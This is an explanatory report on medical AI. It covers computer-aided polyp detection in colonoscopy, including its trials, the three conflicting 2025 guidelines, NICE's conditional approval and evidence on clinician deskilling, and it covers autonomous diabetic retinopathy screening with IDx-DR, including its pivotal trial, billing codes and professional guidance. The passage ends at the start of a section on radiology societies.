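Software that looks for polyps during colonoscopy has been tested in far more randomised trials than software that reads mammograms. Foroutan and colleagues call polyp detection the most researched use of AI in medicine. However, the mammography trial MASAI counted the cancers that appeared after screening, and none of the colonoscopy trials did. In March 2025, three panels published advice based on the same trials and the same computer simulation. One recommended the software, one recommended against it and one made no recommendation.

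### What the software does

During a colonoscopy, a clinician called an endoscopist passes a thin, flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. The endoscopist can remove polyps in the same examination, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, but few polyps become cancers. Adenomas are the main precancerous kind, and larger ones are more dangerous. Sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to see, can also become cancerous. Many other polyps are harmless. Fewer than one in 1,000 polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer, according to a clinical expert cited in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). NICE is the public body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices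 to use.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Someone who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has a rate of 30%, regardless of how many each patient had. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* cites studies in which endoscopists' rates ranged from 7% to 53%, and others suggesting that screening colonoscopies may miss 20–30% of adenomas. Patients whose endoscopist has a low rate are more likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards, so professional societies press their members to keep the rate high.

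Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. A surgeon writing in ASGBI's *The AI in the room*, a piece for British surgeons, recalled "a flash of irritation" when the software first flagged a flat lesion the surgeon had just passed over. The software can only analyse what the camera shows, so it cannot help with a polyp hidden behind a fold.

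Some products also assess whether a polyp is harmless, which might allow the endoscopist to leave it in place. The evidence for this function is weaker. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* describes it as not yet ready to determine whether a polyp needs removing.

### What the trials measured

The shared evidence starts with a systematic review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, give these results:

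| Measure | Without software | With software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Detection rate for harmless polyps | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Average inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

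The detection rate rose by eight percentage points, a large gain for the field, but most of the additional adenomas were small. Without the software, nearly one in five of the adenomas that endoscopists found was advanced (0.12 out of 0.65). Of the additional adenomas found with it, only about one in 20 was advanced (0.01 out of 0.22). This comparison is rough, because the figures are rounded and do not all come from the same trials, but it suggests that endoscopists were already finding most of the adenomas that matter.

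The gain also varied. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, experienced endoscopists had a detection rate of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it. Endoscopists also always know whether the software is on, so those who expect it to help may search harder when it is on or less hard when it is off.

### From adenomas to cancers

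To learn whether the software prevents cancer, researchers would have to follow a very large number of patients for many years. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, calls such trials impractical and prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore use microsimulations, which are computer models that follow invented individuals one at a time and add up what happens to them.

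The model behind the 2025 guidelines simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a screening colonoscopy, with and without the software. It assumed that everyone attended screening and every follow-up. Its link between detection rates and later cancers came from an observational study of endoscopists. In effect, when the software raised an endoscopist's detection rate, the model gave their patients the lower cancer risk of people examined by a better endoscopist.

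For every 10,000 people, the model estimated 71 bowel cancers with the software and 82 without it, and 13 deaths from bowel cancer instead of 15. But 635 more follow-up colonoscopies were needed, because guidelines tell patients with adenomas to come back for surveillance. The trade-off is therefore:

635 extra colonoscopies / 11 cancers avoided = about 58 per cancer avoided
635 extra colonoscopies / 2 deaths avoided = about 318 per death avoided

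The figure for deaths is very sensitive to rounding. If the unrounded number of deaths avoided were between 1.5 and 2.5, the result could range from 254 to 423. Bretthauer and colleagues also describe the 635 as patients who need surveillance, not as examinations. Counting examinations would raise both ratios if some of those patients need several colonoscopies.

A larger problem is the assumption that higher detection means fewer cancers. Clinical experts told NICE that the studies behind this link predate AI, and that the link probably reflects good technique. A careful endoscopist exposes more of the bowel wall and so finds more polyps of every kind, including the dangerous ones. The software doesn't improve technique, and the extra polyps it finds are mostly small adenomas. If the experts are right, the estimate of 11 cancers avoided per 10,000 is too optimistic. But a small adenoma may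 take longer than ten years to become a cancer, so the model could also leave out some of the benefit, along with some of the later colonoscopies. It isn't clear which error is larger. Under GRADE, the evidence was of very low certainty for cancers and low certainty for deaths.

### Three answers

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy asked its members to volunteer for a panel and chose 23 of the 94 who applied. In December 2024 the panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of the software. The recommendation covers screening and the surveillance of people who have had polyps, but not patients with symptoms. The majority believed that most well-informed patients who had already decided to have a colonoscopy would want the software, because it might slightly reduce their risk of cancer.

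The second panel worked for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation, which together publish rapid guidelines. The panel is not a professional body, though about half its members were clinicians. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) reports its weak recommendation against routine use. The panel thought that the benefits were small and uncertain, and that the burden of more frequent colonoscopies was likely to affect many patients. It added that individual decisions may be appropriate where a hospital already has the software.

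In Sultan, Shung and colleagues' *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) declined to recommend for or against the software. It cited very low certainty and "the close tradeoff between the desirable and undesirable effects", according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025). In its own summary, the AGA leans slightly towards adoption. It tells clinicians not to feel obliged to use the software but encourages them to start as the systems improve.

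| | European society | *BMJ* panel | AGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Weakly for | Weakly against | None |
| Patients covered | Screening and surveillance | All adults having a colonoscopy | All adults having a colonoscopy |
| Members | 23 clinicians | 11 clinicians, 7 methodologists, 3 patients | Clinicians and methodologists |
| Industry ties | No vote for members with ties to CADe companies | No relevant interests among members | No industry funding, but one co-author consults for two makers |
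| Perspective | Individual patient | Individual patient, with health systems to follow | Patient outcomes, with some attention to resources |
| Detection rate | Secondary outcome | Secondary outcome | "Important surrogate outcome" |

### Why the panels disagreed

*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Endoscopy*, attributes the split to uncertain data, different values and the choice of panel members. It points out that the European society's panel had only clinicians, the AGA's included methodologists but no patients, and the *BMJ*'s included both.

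The role of values is clearest in the two options that the European society put to its panel. Both described the benefits as uncertain and listed the same burdens of more surveillance, anxiety and overdiagnosis. They differed in whether they gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer (the option in favour) or to avoiding those burdens (the option against). Descriptions of the evidence also varied with the conclusion. The *BMJ* panel described the simulated effect on cancer, 11 cases per 10,000, as "little to no effect", while the European society called it a small but real reason to use the software.

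Patients' own views should have settled this, but nobody had good data on them. A review for the *BMJ* panel found that patients value lower mortality and good care and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent surveillance. It did not show how many colonoscopies a typical patient would accept to avoid one cancer. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the *BMJ* panel found no relevant studies of preferences about the software itself, so both panels inferred what most patients would want and reached opposite conclusions.

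Panel membership may well have affected the panels' conclusions. Endoscopists' competence is measured by their adenoma detection rate, so a tool that raises it has an obvious appeal to them, even if it does little for patients. But three panels are too few to show this, and the pattern is inconsistent. Six of the 19 European clinicians who voted opposed the software. If four more had joined them, the society would have advised against it. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA guideline, and a colleague, Dennis Shung, helped write both the AGA guideline, which took no position, and the *BMJ* guideline, which advised against the software.

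The voting procedure is an underrated reason for the panels' different answers. The European society followed the *BMJ* initiative in offering its members only a weak recommendation for or against the software, while the AGA also had the option of making no recommendation. With evidence this evenly balanced, a panel that has to choose a side may end up on either one, and some of the European and *BMJ* panellists might have preferred to make no recommendation, as the AGA did.

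Conflicts of interest don't explain the split well. The panel that favoured the software had a rule against voting by members with ties to its makers, though it's not entirely clear how the rule was applied, since four authors declared links to endoscopy companies and only three panel members lacked a vote. The AGA guideline did not endorse the software. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the AGA paid for the guideline without outside money, but one co-author was a consultant to Fujifilm and Olympus, which both sell such software.

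Income does not explain the difference either. An American gastroenterologist paid per procedure would earn more from 635 additional colonoscopies per 10,000 patients, yet the American association was less favourable than the European one. In a public system with a waiting list, the same colonoscopies would take appointments from other patients. The AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* lists access to colonoscopy, cost-effectiveness and the effect on resources among the gaps in the evidence.

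A weak recommendation in either direction leaves the choice to doctor and patient, so the disagreement should matter little to them, but they have that choice only where the hospital has bought the software. Larry Kim, then the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News, in the article that The Hospitalist carried, that his practice used one product in its affiliated hospitals but had chosen not to install it at its own endoscopy centres. Kim, who had no part in the guideline, thought that bodies with different priorities "could reasonably decide to recommend either for or against" the software. The *BMJ* panel has promised to consider the health system's point of view in a later version, which would be more useful to buyers.

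### England's conditional approval

NICE had to take the health system's point of view from the start. In November 2025, it proposed letting the NHS use five products while their makers collected more evidence (*New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs*). The final guidance, in March 2026, added a sixth. The six are CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO.

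The approval comes with conditions:

- Hospitals may pay for the software from ordinary NHS funds for four years, but the companies must organise the funding for the research.
- NICE will contact the companies every year to check that they are collecting the evidence, and may revise or withdraw the guidance if they are not.
- The companies must submit their results at the end of the four years, and NICE will then decide whether the NHS can adopt the products routinely.
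- Endoscopists may use the software only as an aid, and only for finding polyps. Judging whether a polyp is harmless remains a matter for research.
- The approval does not cover people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Most trials excluded them, and their bowels or polyps may look different.

The three panels judged the software as a class, so their advice applies equally to the best and worst products. NICE judged each product separately. It withheld endorsement from Argus, Discovery and EMIS because their trials had not shown a statistically significant gain in detection, and from ENDOANGEL because the assessors had no price for it and could not estimate its value.

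The committee had much the same doubts as the *BMJ* panel. It accepted that the six products raise the detection rate but was unsure whether they find more large adenomas or serrated lesions, and it wanted future studies to report detection by type and size. Its economic model estimated that every product it covered was cost-effective, but the differences were so small and uncertain that each had only about a 50% probability of being so. Some members noted that minor changes to the assumptions could reverse the result.

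NICE's *Resource impact summary report* lists GI Genius at £29,000, or £1,500 a month by subscription. If one subscription served a room where endoscopists did 1,000 colonoscopies a year (an invented number), the software would cost £18 per examination. In the simulation, about 909 people need an examination with the software to avoid one cancer, so for each cancer avoided the hospital would spend about £16,000 on software and also have to provide the 58 extra colonoscopies.

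NICE's arrangement resembles GRADE's option of recommending a treatment only in research, except that ordinary hospitals may use the products in the meantime. It also gives NICE more power than any of the three panels. If the software performs worse than hoped, NICE can withdraw the guidance under which hospitals use it, while the panels can only change their advice. NICE has also set a deadline for its own review.

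Two features could weaken the arrangement. The makers are responsible for producing the evidence, though NICE has specified what it wants. Four years may also be too short to count cancers that appear after colonoscopy, the outcome the committee considered most important. Experts told the committee that a study of one of the six products is already collecting data on these cancers, but it is unclear what NICE will be able to conclude about the other five.

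### Do endoscopists get worse without it?

The three panels could not consider a study published five months after their guidelines. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists perform without the software once they are used to it.

They studied four Polish centres that introduced one product, ENDO-AID, at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. In the trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with those from about three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations while staff got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

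| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before introduction, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

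In the later period in Poland, detection was 2.9 points higher with the software than without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but still 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists in other trials may also have done worse than usual in the unaided group. If that happened in the randomised trials, part of the eight-point gain came from poorer unaided detection rather than from the software's help.

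Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. A change in the patients would lower detection with and without the software, and both later rates were below the earlier one, although the difference for colonoscopies with the software was not significant after adjustment. Busier endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

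"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months. If that is right, any real effect is more likely to come from reduced attention than from a loss of skill, and might be easier to reverse.

The number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063. The study was too small to support strong conclusions about advanced adenomas. But someone who thinks the extra small adenomas found by the software hardly matter should not be very worried when endoscopists miss some small adenomas without it.

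Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in a three-year, single-centre study with over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on that study, reports that endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at unaided examinations, while the others neither improved nor declined. Okumura's team included developers of the software, and the study had no beginners. NICE's committee also considered a large British study that covered periods before the software was introduced and after it was withdrawn, but thought it too hard to separate overreliance from changes in the patients. On this evidence, a modest loss of attention and no effect both seem plausible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work with and without the software in random order.

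### Training and new evidence

The European society published a training curriculum in December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues' *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The society's experts had voted on its statements in February, six months before the Polish study appeared. The curriculum still looks like a response to that study, because it cites it and its lead author, Yuichi Mori, also co-wrote the study. The society had already warned of deskilling in 2019.

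The curriculum requires endoscopists to be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, to understand how it works and to know the biases that affect its users. These include automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore it after seeing it make mistakes. There were no prospective studies of training, so the experts could not use GRADE and the statements are expert opinion. They made no recommendation on whether trainees should learn with the software from the beginning or only after mastering the basics.

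In its most practical statement, the society asks units to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI. A unit that uses the software for every patient will learn how well endoscopists perform with it, but not whether they are getting worse without it. To find that out, the unit would have to switch the software off occasionally, as happened in the Polish trial. The society does not ask units to do this, and it has no power to make them monitor anything.

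The AGA said in 2025 that it would update its guideline within one to two years, or between spring 2026 and spring 2027. Sultan told GI & Hepatology News, in the article that The Hospitalist carried, that the next version of the software might be better at finding flat serrated polyps and other lesions that matter more. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, still describes the guidance as giving no definitive answer on routine use.

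The most relevant new trial supports the *BMJ* panel's reading. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan, in settings where endoscopists already had high detection rates. Overall, colonoscopy with the software met the test for being no worse than ordinary colonoscopy. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in their stools. The additional adenomas in that subgroup were mostly tiny, and under American guidelines they meant more frequent follow-up colonoscopies.

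## Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

A primary care office in the United States can use software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs without an eye doctor looking at them. In mammography and colonoscopy, a doctor still decides what the software's marks mean. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first such eye system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which was also the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. American radiology societies have opposed autonomous AI for reading scans, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the national society of eye physicians, applied for the billing code that lets doctors charge for IDx-DR.

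### The disease and the test

Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Tiny bulges in the vessels appear first, followed by bleeding and areas that get too little blood. In the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, the retina grows abnormal new vessels. At any stage, fluid can leak into and swell the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of its annual standards of care, retinopathy is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries.

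People can have advanced retinopathy without noticing anything. In one large trial that the Association cites, laser treatment reduced severe vision loss from 15.9% of eyes to 6.4%. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). A test in the primary care office could reach people who never see an eye doctor.

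With IDx-DR, a member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are sharp and well exposed and show the right parts of the retina. If they still aren't good enough after three attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. Separate detectors then search the images for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. This category includes any swelling of the macula, and the Academy's guidelines call for more than a yearly check for patients in it. The system sends the result straight to the patient's electronic record, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes, and the office refers patients with a positive result to an eye doctor.

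### The pivotal trial

Michael Abràmoff, an eye researcher at the University of Iowa, founded IDx and led the trial on which the FDA based much of its decision. Between January and July 2017, he and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The staff who ran the system had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training.

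The reference standard was demanding. Certified photographers took cross-sectional scans of the macula and stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's results. An ordinary eye examination would also fall short of this standard. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes with a lens and a light found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that photographs revealed.

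Of the participants, 819 had both a full reference grading and a result from the software. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, including all 16 with the proliferative form, and cleared 556 of the other 621. The researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and they adjusted the specificity for this. Their main estimates were a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7).

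Another 33 of the 852 people with a full reference grading had photographs the software could not read. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, so an office can't treat an unreadable result as a negative one.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The estimates did exceed those goals, but the formal test only had to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%, and the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 82%. A further 40 participants had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed the formal test.

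IDx paid for the trial, but several safeguards limited its influence over it. The FDA advised on the design and endpoints. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began, serviced it during the trial and kept the results from the company until the data were final. Few of the early studies of AI products in mammography or colonoscopy seem to have had safeguards this strong.

The trial measured the system's agreement with expert readers. It did not follow patients to see whether they went to an eye doctor or kept their sight, so agreement is a surrogate outcome. It is probably a better surrogate than a count of small polyps, because trials have shown that treating retinopathy saves vision.

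The software is also designed to detect only one disease. The Wisconsin readers noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, and changes that can indicate macular degeneration in 26. The software gave 19 of these 37 people a negative result. A patient who takes "not detected" to mean healthy eyes may skip the full examination that would find these other conditions.

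### What eye doctors lose and gain

Suppose 10,000 patients take the test and 20% of them have more than mild retinopathy, a little less than in the trial. Suppose also that patients with unreadable photographs are as likely as the rest to have it. The trial's figures then give:

Readable: 10,000 × 96.1% = 9,610 (1,922 with retinopathy, 7,688 without)
Found: 1,922 × 87.2% = 1,676
Correctly cleared: 7,688 × 90.7% = 6,973

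| Result | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Retinopathy found | 1,676 |
| Retinopathy missed | 246 |
| Wrongly referred | 715 |
| Correctly spared a referral | 6,973 |
| Photographs unreadable, so referred | 390 |

The office would refer 2,781 people. It would tell the other 7,219 that the software had found nothing, but about one in 29 of them would have retinopathy. Many of those people would be tested again the next year, though the software might miss the same eye again.

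Only about half of the 10,000 patients would otherwise have gone to an eye doctor. If all of them would have gone, the profession would lose 72% of these examinations. Without the software, eye doctors would examine 5,000 people, about 1,000 of them with retinopathy. With it, they would examine 2,781, about 1,750 of them with retinopathy, so they would do fewer routine examinations and have far more patients to treat. Treatment can take many visits. The American Diabetes Association notes that most patients who get either of two common drugs for a swollen macula need an injection every four to eight weeks in the first year.

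This gain depends on patients keeping their appointments. If fewer than about 57% of those referred turned up, fewer people with retinopathy would reach an eye doctor than under the old arrangement. This rough calculation assumes that eye doctors recognise every case they see and that the people who go for examinations now are at average risk.

Optometrists, who examine eyes and prescribe glasses but are not medical doctors, perform most of the comprehensive eye examinations that Americans with diabetes receive, according to the American Optometric Association's *AOA ensures Medicare legislation recognizes eye exams*. Ophthalmologists give the injections and laser treatment. The software therefore mainly threatens optometrists' routine work, while it sends ophthalmologists more patients who need treatment. This may best explain why ophthalmologists accepted a system that radiologists might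 have fought, although the Academy has also long wanted more people screened. That interest has lasted, and Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a talk at the Academy's October meeting on how AI could reduce inequalities in eye care, even in a city with as many doctors as Boston.

### How a service gets a billing code

A doctor who wants to charge an American insurer for a new test needs a CPT code. The American Medical Association's *CPT® Editorial Panel* describes how the panel decides on these codes. The Association's board must approve all 21 panel members. Medical specialty societies nominate 12 of them, and insurers' organisations have three seats. Medicare and the FDA send representatives who can comment but not vote.

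Specialty societies, individual doctors, hospitals, insurers and other interested parties can apply for a code. The Association's staff check the application, and advisers comment on it. Most of the advisers are doctors nominated by the specialty societies. The panel then adds or revises a code, rejects the application, postpones it or sends it to a working group.

Permanent codes belong to Category I. The American Medical Association's *Criteria for CPT® codes* sets five requirements:

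- The FDA has cleared or approved any device or drug that needs its permission.
- Many practitioners across the United States perform the service.
- They perform it as often as its purpose would suggest, so a test for a common disease should have a high volume.
- The service is consistent with current medical practice.
- Published research documents that it works.

The panel wants actual procedure counts, not projections. It also asks whether practitioners with no ties to the company use the service, according to the American Medical Association's *Code change application instructions & guidance*.

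Category III codes are temporary codes for emerging technology and have much looser requirements. Practitioners must have performed the service on people, and the applicant needs one further kind of support, such as the backing of a single adviser from a field that would use the service or peer-reviewed research on its potential efficacy.

Neither category requires evidence that the service improves patient outcomes. The panel decides whether a service is real, distinct and established, a narrower question than a GRADE panel would ask.

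Since 2021 the panel has also sorted medical software into three classes. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* gives the definitions, which the panel revised in May 2026. The examples in this table are approximate:

| Class | What the software produces | Who interprets it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Relevant data, but no score or conclusion | The doctor | Marks on a mammogram |
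| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, but no conclusion | The doctor | A cancer risk score for a mammogram |
| Autonomous | A conclusion, reached without a doctor's involvement | The software | IDx-DR |

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or action, and a doctor accepts or rejects it. At level II, the software acts unless someone stops it in time. At level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues until a doctor intervenes. A doctor also reviews its performance. IDx-DR looks like level I, because someone in the office still has to make the referral.

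These classes show doctors and insurers how much supervision a service needs, but they don't certify that the software is safe enough for its level. The American Medical Association says autonomous recommendations should be shown to be valid, especially at levels II and III, but it sets no threshold. The panel has accepted 43 codes under this scheme, compared with one in 2021, according to the Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most AI services start in Category III.

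### The Academy's code and its price

The code for autonomous eye screening, 92229, started in Category I. The Academy submitted the application with the manufacturer's support. In June 2019, only 14 months after the FDA's authorisation, the company announced that the panel had accepted it. Digital Diagnostics' *New CPT code for Automated Point-of-care Retinal Imaging* (2019) says that IDx-DR had by then tested "thousands" of people in the United States and Europe. That is a small number compared with the more than 30 million Americans who have diabetes, so if the panel's standard on volume was the same then as it is now, the panel applied it generously.

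Once a code exists, a volunteer committee of 31 doctors and other health professionals, known as the RUC, advises Medicare on how to value the service. Specialty societies survey their members and recommend values to the committee, according to the American Medical Association's *Lifecycle of a code*. A society can therefore apply for a code, nominate an adviser who comments on the application, and later propose what Medicare should pay for the service.

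For 92229, Medicare departed from this procedure by leaving the price to the regional contractors that process its claims, rather than accepting the committee's recommendation or setting a national price. The American Academy of Ophthalmology objected from the start that this would be slower and less certain, and it sent the contractors its own recommended price. According to the Academy's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*, from early 2021, three contractors agreed to pay about $55 per test. A fourth set the price at $29.45 in Ohio and $28.42 in Kentucky.

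The Academy argued that the low price would delay access in Kentucky, which had the fifth-highest rate of diabetes among adults in the country. It also said that ophthalmologists in the two states might earn less from the test. A Kentucky clinic that tested 500 Medicare patients a year would receive about $13,000 less than a Florida clinic that did the same. Alabama's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, also set a low price. It began paying $28.08 for the test in October 2023, according to its *New Coverage for procedure code 92229*.

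The societies may lose some of their influence over payment. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* reports that in July 2026 Medicare officials proposed a separate payment category for diagnostic software in hospital outpatient care. That month they also proposed several Medicare billing codes to replace CPT codes. According to the Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, this signals that Medicare might move away from the Association's codes and pricing committee.

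### The bill the Academy would not support

The Academy had been less welcoming to an earlier plan for screening in primary care offices. In July 2018, two House members introduced the *Diabetic Vision Loss and Blindness Prevention Act of 2018*. It would have required Medicare to pay when a primary care office photographed a patient's retina and sent the photographs to be read elsewhere. Only board-certified ophthalmologists could have read the images. The bill also set a minimum payment under an existing billing code, 92250.

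The American Academy of Ophthalmology withheld its support even though the bill would have reserved reading the images for its own members. In *Academy Seeks Changes to Congressional Proposal for Expanding Remote Retinal Imaging Services*, the Academy said it shared the aim of more screening but considered 92250 the wrong code. It added that Congress rarely writes a particular code into law and that doing so would set harmful precedents.

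The Academy turned down a monopoly on reading the images and soon afterwards applied for a code under which no person reads them, so a simple desire to protect members' work doesn't explain its decisions. The two positions are consistent if its concern was who controls billing codes. Specialty societies have a lot of influence on the CPT panel, but they can lose in Congress, as the American College of Radiology did over payment for mammography CAD. The Academy may also have been right that the code was a poor fit.

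The optometrists' objections are easier to trace to their work. The American Optometric Association opposed the 2018 bill, which left its members out, and supported a new version in November 2019 that let them read the images. It also required the government to teach Medicare patients the importance of yearly comprehensive eye examinations. Under the new version, once a photograph showed any retinopathy, the patient had to have a full examination and could no longer rely on photographs. These changes protected optometrists' income, but the last two also had a medical reason, because photographs can miss other eye diseases.

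### The American Diabetes Association's position

The American Diabetes Association's standards guide the doctors who treat diabetes, many of whom would use the test in their own offices. A committee from several professions updates the standards every year. By 2025 the Association accepted retinal photographs, read either remotely or by an FDA-approved algorithm, as a suitable way to screen, according to the insurer Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline*.

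Recommendation 12.6 of the 2026 standards calls both kinds of programme "appropriate screening strategies", provided that they can refer patients promptly for a full examination. The Association gives this recommendation a B, its second-highest grade, which it uses for recommendations supported by good observational studies. The recommendations on laser treatment and injections have an A.

The explanation that follows is more cautious. The Association lists three approved systems (LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS) and notes that each has published trials of its accuracy, but says the benefits and best use of such screening "have yet to be fully determined". This is consistent with the recommendation, because the Association is fairly confident that the software can recognise retinopathy but less sure how much using it improves patients' health.

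The B grade is hard to interpret, however, because it covers both remote reading by people and autonomous AI. Remote reading is the older method and may account for much of the support.

The Association also says that photographs are no substitute for a comprehensive examination with dilated pupils. It wants people with type 2 diabetes to have one from an eye doctor or optometrist as soon as they are diagnosed. Yet the FDA authorised IDx-DR for people with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, a group that includes many who have never had an eye examination. On a strict reading of the standards, these patients need the full examination as well as the software. In practice, some will get only the software, which is probably better than nothing. The 2027 standards did not appear to be out by early December 2026.

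The Association reached a more favourable conclusion than the colonoscopy panels, though it had much less trial evidence. Much of the difference comes from the care patients would get without the AI. A skilled endoscopist still looks for polyps during a colonoscopy without the software, but a patient who doesn't have the eye test may have no examination at all.

### Use, conflicts of interest and failure

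The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. That figure measures distribution more than use, because a clinic may own the camera but rarely use it. Insurance claims under code 92229 would be a better measure of use. The American Diabetes Association says that most insurance plans cover the test, so price and the daily running of a small practice are more likely obstacles than a lack of coverage.

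The clearest conflicts of interest on record involve the company. It paid for the main trial, which its founder led, and it supported the application for the CPT code. The CPT process requires participants to disclose their conflicts, but the American Medical Association's page on the CPT panel lists the members but not their interests. The American Diabetes Association publishes a disclosure for everyone who contributes to its standards.

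If the software began to miss retinopathy, neither association would have to act first, because both rely on the FDA's authorisation. A product that lost it would no longer fit the recommendation or meet the criteria for the code. The weakness is that neither association checks the products itself. The code covers a service, so the panel could not use it to exclude one bad product without also affecting competitors, which have their own evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included staff of the company behind AEYE-DS, reports three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

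The maker of IDx-DR has a financial reason to watch for errors because it accepts liability by contract for the system's output, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. The American Medical Association recommended in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI accept this liability, but it cannot require them to.

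## American radiologists and physicians: rules for using AI in place of product approval

In 2020, two years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR to work without a specialist, the main American radiology societies asked the agency to hold off on authorising AI to read scans on its own. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has since become much more supportive of AI. It still leaves product approval to the FDA, but it has written rules for practices that use AI, covering who may use it, how to test it on site and who can switch it off. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors of every specialty, has taken a similar approach.

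### The 2020 letter

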